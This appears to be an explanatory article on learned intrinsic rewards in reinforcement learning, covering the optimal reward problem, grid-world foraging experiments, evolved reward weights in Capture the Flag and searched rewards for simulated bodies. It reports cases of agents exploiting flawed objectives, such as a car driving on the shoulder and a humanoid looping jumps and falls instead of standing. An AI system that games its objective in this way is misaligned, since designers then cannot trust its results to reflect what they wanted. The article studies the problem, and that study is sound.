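# Learned intrinsic rewards: when they preserve the designer's objective and when they distort it

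## The designer's reward and the agent's reward

A learned intrinsic reward is a number used to train an artificial agent, produced at least partly by search or learning rather than by a formula that a person fixed in advance. It replaces or supplements the score that the designer will use to judge the agent. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where Harry Harlow used it in 1950 to describe the motivation of rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber formulated curiosity in a way that a learning program could use. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked the more general question of which possible reward makes an agent do best by its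 designer's standard.

Training pushes an agent toward whatever raises its reward. When that reward is a learned intrinsic reward instead of the designer's own, training can make the agent much better at what the designer wants, but it can also lead the agent to pursue something else.

### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, has a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A battery-powered robot collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is the part of the robot's software that makes the high-level decisions. Everything else, including the robot's arm and battery, is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, here whether the battery is high or low, and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go home and recharge. The environment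 then returns a new state and a reward: +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, for instance "search when high, recharge when low". The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish, such as a single game) or over a lifetime, meaning all the episodes through which one agent learns. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

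$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that collects a can now, nothing on the next step and another can on the third gets a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the battery dies on the third step instead, the return is 1 + 0 − 2.43 = −1.43. The first reward is the same in both cases, so it gives little indication of which course was wise. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state. In this problem a low battery carries no penalty itself, but it has a low value because the penalty for a dead battery tends to follow.

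### The score and the training signal

In the can example, the same number measures how well the robot did and trains the robot, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The designer's objective is the reward or score by which the designer judges the agent. An intrinsic reward is a reward that trains the agent, differs from the designer's objective and is meant to serve it. Work with an evolutionary slant calls the designer's objective "fitness", and most engineering papers call it "extrinsic reward". *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls it an "objective reward function", and *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, refers simply to the designer's goals.

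The textbook's advice is to make the agent's reward match the designer's. The reward should convey what the designer wants and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them and lose the game. This advice is sound for an agent that can learn from wins alone, but many agents can't.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a case where the advice fails. Their simulated agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's objective counts only eating: one point for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experimenters trained agents on 3,240 different reward functions and scored them by the designer's objective. The best function gave −0.05 for a step both hungry and thirsty and −0.01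 for a step hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which the designer's objective ignores. Every function that beat the best eating-only reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and scores peaked when thirst added 0.04 to it. Some functions rewarded the absence of thirst so strongly that their agents drank plenty but scored poorly on eating.

The two standards can even weight time differently. The agents in that experiment discounted their rewards with γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counted for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The designer counted every step without hunger equally.

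A second gap arises earlier, between what a designer wants and the score the designer writes down. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proved that a designer's preferences can be expressed as a single reward number, computed from the latest experience, if and only if they obey five axioms. Some reasonable-looking goals break these axioms, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another at or above zero. Preserving the designer's objective means preserving the score, including any faults it has.

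### What "intrinsic" means

All of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues explained in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), so for animals "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" cannot mean "inside the body" and "from the outside world". Food is an object in the world, but the brain produces the signal that reinforces eating, and the strength of that signal depends on how full the animal is. Conversely, intrinsic motivation can depend on something outside the animal. Harlow's monkeys were intrinsically motivated by any psychologist's account, yet their motivation depended on an external puzzle. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the "agent" of the theory is the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. The machinery that computes the reward lies outside that component even when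 it lies inside the skull.

The remaining difference is the degree to which a behavior directly affects reproductive success. Eating does so more directly than play, whose effect depends on a long and uncertain chain of causes. Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard feature separates the two kinds of reward.

Other current definitions classify some rewards differently. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves "intrinsic" for rewards computed only from what the agent observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. This excludes a reward that checks an answer against a hidden key, though such a reward may well be intrinsic in the sense of a training signal that differs from the designer's score. In work on language models, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats correctness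 as extrinsic and a bonus for well-formed answer tags as intrinsic. That bonus fits the definition by purpose, but a person wrote it, so it is not a learned reward.

An intrinsic reward is also not a value function, although both can favour an action long before it pays off. Barto's example is an early backgammon move that sets up a win much later. A value function can credit the move at once, because experience has taught the agent what such positions lead to. If wins stopped following, further experience would pull the estimate down. Psychologists see the same thing in animals: a learned signal for food loses its force unless food keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore goes on motivating without any such pairing. An intrinsic reward plays the second part. The agent's predictions answer to it, and nothing in the agent's own learning checks it against the designer's objective.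 (The value function can in turn drift from the reward in unfamiliar situations, as the forum post *Reward Function Design* points out, so that what an agent pursues need not match its reward either.)

Agents come by intrinsic rewards in several ways:

- Evolution or program search tries many reward functions and keeps those whose agents score well.
- Gradient learning adjusts the numerical parameters of a reward function, following their effect on the designer's objective through the agent's own learning step; this slope is the meta-gradient.
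- A curiosity formula, which a person writes, turns the errors or uncertainty of the agent's learned model of the world into reward.
- A language model can take its own confidence in an answer as the reward for giving it.

Curiosity methods usually add a weighted intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the sum as $r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta r_t^{i}$, where $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is its weight. *VendiRL* (2025) notes that a reward computed from a learning network changes as the network learns, so the same action in the same state can earn different amounts at different points in training, even though the formula stays the same.

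### The inner and the outer loop

Search and gradient learning share a two-level structure. The inner loop trains an agent on the current intrinsic reward. The outer loop measures how well that agent does on the designer's objective and changes the intrinsic reward to improve the result. The cycle then repeats with a new agent or the same one.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) use gradients to learn an intrinsic reward function. Each lifetime begins with a new random policy and a task drawn from a set of tasks, and only the reward function carries over from the previous lifetime. The agent updates its policy to earn more intrinsic reward and never trains directly on the designer's extrinsic reward. A neural network computes the intrinsic reward from the history of the lifetime so far, including the extrinsic rewards the agent has collected.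 An outer loop adjusts this network so that agents collect more extrinsic reward over their whole lifetime.

A more recent system has a language model write the reward. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, give a small model a few ready-made measurements of an agent's run through a simulated household: whether it completed the task, and how good its steps were in the first, middle and last third. The small model combines them into a formula. One possible formula is

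$$g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3},$$

which gives 1.25 to a successful run whose step scores average 0.5, 1 and 0 over the three thirds. It also subtracts reward for good steps near the end, which few people would think to do. Each formula trains its own agent, a larger language model. The agent's success rate on a fifth of the training tasks, held back for this purpose, then becomes the reward that trains the formula-writer. Cheng and colleagues speak of an "empirical meta-gradient", but their method never differentiates through the inner training. It needs only the final scores, at the price of a training run for every formula it tries.

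The two outer loops optimize different things. Zheng and colleagues add up everything the agent earns while learning, so slow learning lowers the score, while Cheng and colleagues score only the final policy after a fixed amount of training. A hand-written curiosity formula does not need an outer loop. If a person picks the formula and β once and never changes them, no later step moves that reward toward the designer's objective.

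### Three senses of "preserve"

Preserving the designer's objective can mean three things, and an intrinsic reward can do one without doing another.

1. Optimum preservation: adding the intrinsic reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged.
2. Training preservation: an agent that trains on the intrinsic reward does at least as well by the designer's objective as it would by training on that objective directly, in the environments that served to choose the reward.
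3. Preservation under shift: the agent still does as well when environments, tasks or the agent itself differ from those.

Suppose the can robot also earns half a point for entering any room it has not visited in the past hour. In a two-week trial, it may find the busy rooms sooner and bring back more cans than a robot with the plain reward, so the bonus serves the designer's objective during training. But the best policy under the new reward may keep touring empty rooms for the half-points, and so differ from the best policy under the designer's reward.

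In a 2010 foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and could not see it until it got there. Once the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. With reward for eating alone, the agent ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps, because its faulty model of the world got it stuck. An agent that moved at random ate 60.51. The best reward the experimenters found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the agent had not taken recently from its current position, and with it the agent ate 408.70. This reward achieved training preservation but did not preserve the optimum, because an agent that could see the worm and plan perfectly would earn more of it by cycling through actions it had not taken recently than by heading straight for its food.

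Two rewards with the same best policies can still produce very different results in training. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid, suppose steps without hunger earn a fixed positive reward, and hungry steps earn either 0 or slightly less than 0. The agent's run has no episodes, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, and both versions have the same best policies. Yet the best reward that gave 0 for hungry steps did very poorly in training. According to Singh and colleagues, the likely reason is exploration. The agent's initial value estimates are near zero, so when hungry steps earn a slightly negative reward, actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it goes on to try the rest. When hungry steps earn 0, the agent lacks this push to explore.

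### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. The environment may change, as when the can robot moves to an office with another floor plan. The task may change, as when the designer wants bottles instead of cans. The agent may also change, even in the same environment and task, if it gets a new set of actions, a longer memory or a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues tested a change of learning algorithm by giving a reward learned with one type to agents that used another, and it still helped them learn.

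A change in the environment counts as a shift only if it falls outside the training distribution. In one of Zheng and colleagues' worlds, two objects swapped payoffs every 250 episodes, and the outer loop trained the reward over many lifetimes containing these swaps. The learned reward came to penalise the agent's settled habit a few episodes before each swap. A swap on an irregular schedule would have been a shift.

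Tests of shift also differ in what they carry over. Zheng and colleagues keep the reward and use it to train a new agent under the new conditions, which tests the reward itself. Cheng and colleagues keep the trained agent and stop training, which tests what the agent learned from the reward. They used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science tasks. With the version of their method that picks a new reward for each round of training, agents reached 98.2% success on familiar tasks, 95.3% on unseen variants of them and 31.3% on types of task held out of training. Agents that trained only on task success, the designer's own score, reached 21.1%, 13.7% and 10.9%. Although the agent fails more than two thirds of the held-out tasks, the searched reward still passes there by the third definition, which compares it with training on the designer's objective.

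## Why an agent may do better with a reward that is not the designer's

In the hungry-and-thirsty grid, a penalty for thirst led the agent to eat more, although the designer's objective did not count drinking. For any agent and any score, one can ask which training reward leads to the highest score. Singh and colleagues turned this question into an optimisation problem in 2009 and extended it in 2010 to environments that the agent can only partly observe. A solution gives training preservation, but it may well change which policies are best, and it may fail in environments that the search did not cover.

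### The optimal reward problem

The 2010 version defines the optimal reward as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. F is the fitness function, an evolutionary term for the designer's objective. It takes h, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and returns one number, such as the count of meals eaten. The record depends on the agent A, the reward $r_A$ it learns from and the environment E. It also depends on chance, so $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ is a distribution over records. The two expectation signs average over that chance and over environments drawn from the distribution P. $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate rewards, and "arg max" picks the candidate with the highest average fitness.

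A stands for everything about the agent except its reward, including its learning rule, memory and settings, so a reward that is optimal for one agent may be poor for another. F scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, so a reward can raise the score by speeding up learning even if the agent ends with the same policy.

The candidate rewards must include the fitness-based reward, $r_F$, whose sum over a lifetime equals the fitness. If fitness is the number of children, $r_F$ is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the definition for a single environment. The definition also covers many environments, since a random draw at the start could determine which one the agent is in.

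### The Boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues put an agent on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box, which makes six possible layouts. The layout stays fixed for the agent's lifetime. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness.

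The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the discounted reward that will follow. After each step the agent updates it by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big],$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number and sometimes a random one.

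The experimenters tried 54,000 rewards. Each gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, regardless of where the agent stood. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and the boxes held food throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. For each condition, the table compares the best reward with the best fitness-based reward, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry.

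| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
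| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions the best reward favours the half-open state, which encourages the agent to open boxes. When food comes late, the half-open state still brings a penalty, but it is −0.01 instead of −0.05. That difference is enough for the agent to spend the foodless half of its life, 10,000 steps, learning to reach the boxes and open them. The fitness-based reward is −0.01 during those steps whatever the agent does, so opening a box brings the same reward as bumping into a wall. When food arrives, the agent with the best reward begins eating at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn that boxes are worth opening.

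The best reward also changes how the agent eats. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and the average walk between the boxes is shorter. Agents with the best reward run back and forth and eat from both boxes, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly wait beside one box for it to close.

The reward for opening boxes can be too large. With some candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open more often than with the best reward, but did not take the time to eat after opening a box. And if the boxes never held food, even the best reward would lead the agent to spend time opening them without any benefit.

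According to Singh and colleagues, the fitness-based reward performs worse because the agent's lifetime is short. In an unchanging world, a Q-learning agent with enough time would find a fitness-maximising policy from fitness-based reward alone. The reward found by search builds in what all six layouts have in common, that food comes from opening boxes, and leaves the agent to learn where the boxes are.

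### The worm that is never where it was

An agent that hunted for worms in three corridors ate about one worm per lifetime when rewarded only for eating, far fewer than it would have eaten by moving at random. With the best reward found, it ate 409. At each step the agent computed the best policy for its current model of the world, but that model was wrong in a way that more experience did not correct.

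The model estimates probabilities from counts. If situation s′ followed $n_{s,a,s'}$ of the $n_{s,a}$ times the agent took action a in situation s, the model's estimate of the probability of s′ is $n_{s,a,s'}/n_{s,a}$. A "situation" consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry, and whether a worm is in the same square. It does not include where the agent last ate.

Suppose the agent finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm appears in the middle or the bottom corridor, and none can appear at the top again until the agent has eaten elsewhere. The agent's model cannot represent this rule with its counts. Because a step into the top corner once led to a worm, the model gives the next visit some chance of success. That estimate falls to one half after an empty second visit and to one third after an empty third, but it never reaches zero. The model rates untried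 actions even lower, because it treats an action as having no effect until the agent has tried it. The agent therefore keeps returning to the one corridor where the worm cannot be. This trap would produce an average of about one worm per lifetime. In much longer runs of 200,000 steps, Sorg and colleagues measured fewer than two worms per run.

The best reward gets the agent out by including a bonus for actions it has not taken recently. If the agent last took an action in its current position c steps ago, the bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0 for an action just taken, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. With the weights the search found, the bonus for an action last taken ten steps ago is about 0.89, six times the 0.147 reward for eating. The model is still wrong about the food, but the bonus outweighs the error, so the agent works through the corridors systematically.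 The small reward for eating is still necessary because without it the agent would eat only while trying out actions.

Unlike many exploration bonuses, which fade as the agent gains experience, this one must persist because the worm never stops moving. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, could not produce such a lasting change in behaviour.

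A better memory would fix the problem more directly. Sorg and colleagues compared the same agent with one that remembers where it has looked since it last ate. The agent with this memory ate 0.115 worms per step over the long runs. The agent without it, given the best reward, ate 0.075, about two thirds as many, and an agent moving at random ate 0.006.

### Which agents have something to gain

Short lives and poor memories both limit an agent, and Sorg and colleagues proposed that a separate reward helps by compensating for such limits. To make this claim precise, they defined six agents that differ in their reward and in other settings, such as learning rate and planning depth.

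| | Settings the designer happens to favour | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward from the candidate set | D | E | F |

All six are judged by the designer's objective. Moving right or down in the table never lowers the score, because the designer gains options and keeps the old ones, so A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. The paper conjectures that E is strictly better than B in many environments, which would mean that a designer who has already tuned everything else within the limits can still gain by changing the reward. The experiments make the easier comparison of D with A, because finding the best settings is usually intractable.

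Sorg and colleagues expect no gain for unlimited agents. Their paper states this conjecture as a lack of difference between "E and F", but its reason, that unbounded agents can already maximise the designer's return, applies to C and F, the two agents without limits. Sorg restates the claim for C and F. It holds because the unlimited settings include every possible rule for turning a history into an action, so C can copy whatever F does. E does not have this option because it is still limited.

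Sorg and colleagues varied the size of the limit in one experiment. They let the forager see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9, and searched for the best reward separately at each depth. From the worst position, the agent must look eight steps ahead to find any of the designer's reward. At shallower depths it sometimes finds no reward, rates all actions equally and moves at random. Rewarding actions it has not taken recently turns this wandering into a systematic search.

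At depth 0 the agent does not plan, so no reward can help it. At depth 8 or more it plans optimally with the designer's reward, so no other reward can do better. A different reward helps only at depths in between, where the best one was sometimes worth at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect other limits on the agent to show the same pattern. Their test on Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line, partly supports this. Extra reward for height helped at every resolution of the agent's value function except the coarsest, which was too crude for the agent to use the information. That matches the low end of the pattern, but at the high end the gain persisted even at the finest resolution tested.

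The forager needed a reward that pushed it toward neglected places, but an agent with a different limitation can need a different reward. In another world, two squares in the middle are dark and the agent cannot tell them apart. With the designer's reward, it repeatedly enters and leaves the dark room on the same side, because its model predicts some chance of coming out on the other. It eats 0.014 worms per step. The best reward heavily penalises places where the agent's predictions have been poor, so the agent takes the long way round and eats 0.090 worms per step, almost the most that any agent avoiding the room can eat.

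### Why evolution rewards eating

Economists have similarly asked why people want food and sex for their own sake when evolutionary success consists of having descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that a creature that perfectly understood the world's causes and probabilities would do best by wanting only descendants. Their explanation for other desires is that real creatures misjudge the evidence.

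In their model a creature gets one chance to accept or refuse an option, such as a meal. It succeeds, meaning it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It receives a noisy signal about each probability and must turn both signals into estimates by the same rule. Call the true advantage of accepting Δ = p − q and the creature's estimate of that advantage δ. Success has utility 1, and the act of accepting has utility y of its own, so the creature accepts whenever y + δ > 0. The y that produces the most successes satisfies

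$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

The creature should be indifferent between the two choices exactly when they are equally good on average, given its signals. It needs no taste for the act itself (y = 0) if and only if the choices are equally good on average whenever it estimates them to be equal.

One of their examples shows the size of such a correction. Let p be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let the creature observe it perfectly. Let q always be 1/3, while the signal about q is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the creature takes both signals at face value, it overrates refusal on average, and

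$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = t] = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}t.$$

This is zero at t = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. With that added utility for accepting, the creature succeeds about 52.5% of the time, up from 50%. If it knew q, it would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the added utility recovers a little under half of the loss caused by the bad signal.

The correction has to offset the creature's mistakes in close decisions, which can differ from its average mistake. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a creature that is right on average about both options and still benefits from a distaste for one of them, and another that overrates an option on average yet needs a further push toward it. The condition therefore depends on more than the comparison of C with F. A separate reward doesn't help an unlimited agent, or a limited one whose errors cancel out where it is close to indifferent.

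Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can change a creature's desires more easily than it can supply better knowledge. A mutation can easily strengthen a creature's taste for carrots, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the link between carrots and healthy offspring. Building in knowledge of how vitamin A affects the body would take vastly more trial and error. A creature also can't always learn from experience. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills once in a thousand times and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills twice in a thousand times and otherwise causes illness. The mushroom is deadlier per attempt, but most people who eat it get ill and stop. Someone who crosses the swamp a thousand times gets no warning and has a 63% chance of dying there. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance is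 therefore more useful than a fear of mushrooms.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft by Rayo and Robson (2012), models an individual who reasons correctly but lacks some of the facts. Over a long history, evolution has established that food is good, while the individual knows where food is today. Under the paper's assumptions, a utility equal to the number of offspring plus a term for the individual's actions leads to the best choice given both sets of facts. If individuals were born with the evolutionary knowledge, the number of offspring alone would be a sufficient goal.

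The Boxes agent is closer to this second account, since the search over rewards builds in the fact that boxes matter and the agent learns where they are. The forager is closer to Samuelson and Swinkels's creature, because it uses its evidence badly and the best reward only partly compensates.

### "Never worse", and what that assumes

Singh and colleagues argue that switching an agent from the fitness-based reward to the optimal one usually raises its expected fitness and, by definition, cannot lower it. The proof takes one line. Let U(r) be the average fitness that results from reward r. Since $r_F$ is one of the candidates,

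$$U(r_A^*) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} U(r) \ge U(r_F).$$

Bratman and colleagues explicitly require the designer's own reward to be in the set. When it is, the inequality always holds. How much that guarantees a designer depends on the environments, the agent and the fitness function, because U is defined in terms of them.

The inequality guarantees only the average result over the environments in P, and it doesn't apply to environments outside P. In most of the six layouts an agent eats more by running between the boxes, but where the walk is long it might eat more by waiting at one box.

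The agent must also stay the same, including its settings and lifetime, because the best reward can change with either. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, there are worms in one corner and fish in another, and the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, too little time is left afterwards to make fishing worthwhile, so the best reward assigns a high value to worms and a heavy penalty to fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. From 26,000 steps on, it rewards fish and penalises worms. An agent that explores more at random has more trouble getting a worm across uneaten, so for that agent the switch comes at a longer lifetime.

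For every agent lifetime Sorg tested, the reward chosen for that lifetime beat the best version of the designer's own reward. But if an agent that lives for 50,000 steps is given the reward chosen for 25,000, it will keep eating worms, although the designer's reward would have led it to fish by that age. The agent is then not guaranteed to score higher than it would with the designer's reward.

A third assumption is that F measures what the designer wants. Sorg explicitly assumes this and gives the example of a designer who penalises a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then finds that it drives on the shoulder. A search over rewards would not correct the designer's omission, because it would favour whatever got the car to its destination more reliably, including driving on the shoulder.

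The search must also find a better reward. The 54,000 rewards tested in the Boxes experiment are a coarse sample of the possibilities, but Singh and colleagues say that they care about finding rewards that are better than others, whether or not they are the best possible. Noise is a more worrying problem. Each candidate's score is an average over a sample of lifetimes, so the top score out of thousands is probably due partly to luck. This hardly matters when one reward yields 409 worms and the other 1.1, but when scores are close, a reward that is worse than the designer's could rank first. Testing the chosen reward separately guards against this. In the planning-depth experiment, Sorg and colleagues chose rewards by their results over 10,000 steps and then measured them over 200,000 steps in 200 trials.

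Finally, the definition ignores the computation needed to search for a better reward. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a better reward exists, and strong mitigation when an agent performs better even though the search uses some of its own limited computing time. They built agents that adjust their reward while they act. In the board game Othello, such an agent needed nearly twice the computing time per move of an ordinary agent with the same planning settings, but it played better when both had equal computing time. On a small foraging grid, the agent that searched for a reward did better only when computing time was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning further ahead with the designer's reward worked better, and the ordinary agent acted optimally with eleven steps of lookahead.

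## Reward functions found by evolution and by program search

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by listing thousands of candidates and trying every one. That works when a reward depends only on whether an agent is hungry and whether a box is open. A reward for a walking robot, or for a language model that solves maths problems, can take far too many forms to list, so later researchers used the results of earlier trials to decide which rewards to try next. Most of their searches repeat the same steps:

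1. Propose a batch of reward functions.
2. Train a separate agent on each one.
3. Score every trained agent by the designer's objective.
4. Keep the rewards whose agents scored best, vary them to make a new batch, and go back to step 2.

The variation can be a mutation, which is a random change to one reward, or a crossover, which combines parts of two.

The designer's objective is used only in step 3, to filter results, so it can be anything that yields a number at the end of a run, such as a win or a loss. The filter depends only on that score, not on how a reward produces it. Two rewards whose agents score the same therefore rank equally, even if the agents would behave quite differently elsewhere. This kind of search is designed for training preservation, not for keeping the best policies the same.

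### Inherited evaluations and evolved programs

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (David Ackley and Michael Littman, 1991) describes a simulation of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature was born with two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that evaluated its situation. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life and supplied the creature's reward. When an action led to a situation that this network rated more highly, the creature became more likely to repeat the action. Offspring inherited the starting weights of both networks, with mutations, but not what their parents had learned.

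These creatures' evaluation networks spread when their carriers lived long enough to reproduce, without anyone scoring them. As in biology, an inherited liking could outlast the conditions that had favoured it. Populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to last to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

Ackley and Littman were mainly interested in biology, but Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) treated the search as an engineering tool in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Genetic programming evolves small computer programs by mutation and crossover, and here each program was a reward function. A companion paper, Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), reports results on the hungry-and-thirsty grid. With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best one from the brute-force search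 because evolution could produce any number, not just values from a coarse list. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly further.

Niekum then added two or four "distractor" inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4 unrelated to food or water. Progress slowed only a little, which suggests that evolution can find the relevant inputs among irrelevant ones, at least on a small grid. He scored each reward over many placements of food and water, so a reward had to rely on what the placements had in common to score well. His stated aim was to find a reward that defines a new problem, easier than the original but with a closely related solution, rather than one that preserves the original optimum.

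A single score at the end of an agent's lifetime doesn't show which part of the reward function to change. Partly for this reason, Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, called searches that rely on such scores "uninformed" and instead followed the gradient of the designer's objective.

### Thirteen events in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, evolved rewards for a much harder problem. In their version of the video game Quake III Arena, two teams try to steal each other's flags on a randomly generated map. The designer's objective is to win. A player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game and learns the result only at the end, and agents trained on the result alone learned nothing.

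During play, the game registers thirteen kinds of event, such as "I picked up the flag" and "I am tagged without the flag". The standard scoring system gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries a flag, and 1 each for three other events. The remaining seven earn nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own weight $w_i$ for each event i. The agent receives $w_i$ as reward whenever event i occurs, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much reward as it can.

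Thirty agents trained at the same time, playing with and against each other. The system periodically compared two agents, using their match records to estimate how often a team of the first would beat a team of the second. If one agent was clearly worse, it copied the other's policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. After a change, the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again, so that it had time to learn with the new weights before they were judged.

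The researchers decided which events were good by choosing the sign of every starting weight, which was positive for capturing a flag and negative for being tagged. A mutation only multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so evolution could change a weight's size but not its sign. Because policies were copied between agents, an agent's final skill came from a whole series of rewards. The last set of weights suited players that were already strong, and a beginner might have learned poorly from it.

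The trained agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen. Two professional game testers still won only a quarter of their games after twelve hours of practice against a fixed pair of agents. Agents trained by self-play on the standard points stopped improving before they reached the level of strong humans. But the winning agents also had a new memory that worked at two speeds, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the evolved reward weights.

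The testers did find a weakness on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on. After spending six hours studying the agents' favourite routes, they won consistently by avoiding those routes. This strategy no longer worked when the map changed every game. The flaw would hardly have affected the agents' average win rate over random maps against opponents from the same population.

### Simulated bodies, and a flawed score

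In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) started from expert-tuned rewards for agents controlling simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The standard humanoid reward adds terms for speed and staying upright and subtracts terms for effort and impact. The search kept the terms but changed their weights, training up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. Although they call the method evolutionary, the search used a statistical model to choose each new set of weights, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones based on the scores so far.

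With one of the two learning algorithms, the best searched reward improved on the standard one by 489% when the designer's objective was the distance the humanoid travelled, even though the experimenters had tuned the learning settings of the agent with the standard reward. A second set of tests bears on a conjecture by Sorg and colleagues that a designer who has tuned everything else can still gain by changing the reward. In these tests, the objective was the standard reward itself. Agents with searched rewards and default learning settings beat agents with the standard reward and tuned settings on all four tasks with one algorithm and on two of the four with the other, so even a designer whose objective is the standard reward may do better by training an agent on a different one.

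The videos, however, show that neither search produced what most people would call standing up in a task where the humanoid should do so. The search for a high standard return produced an agent that jumped and fell over in a loop, and the search for height produced one that rose steadily to just above kneeling. Each search optimized the objective it was given, so a better search would only have exploited the same objective more thoroughly.

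### Rewards that language models write

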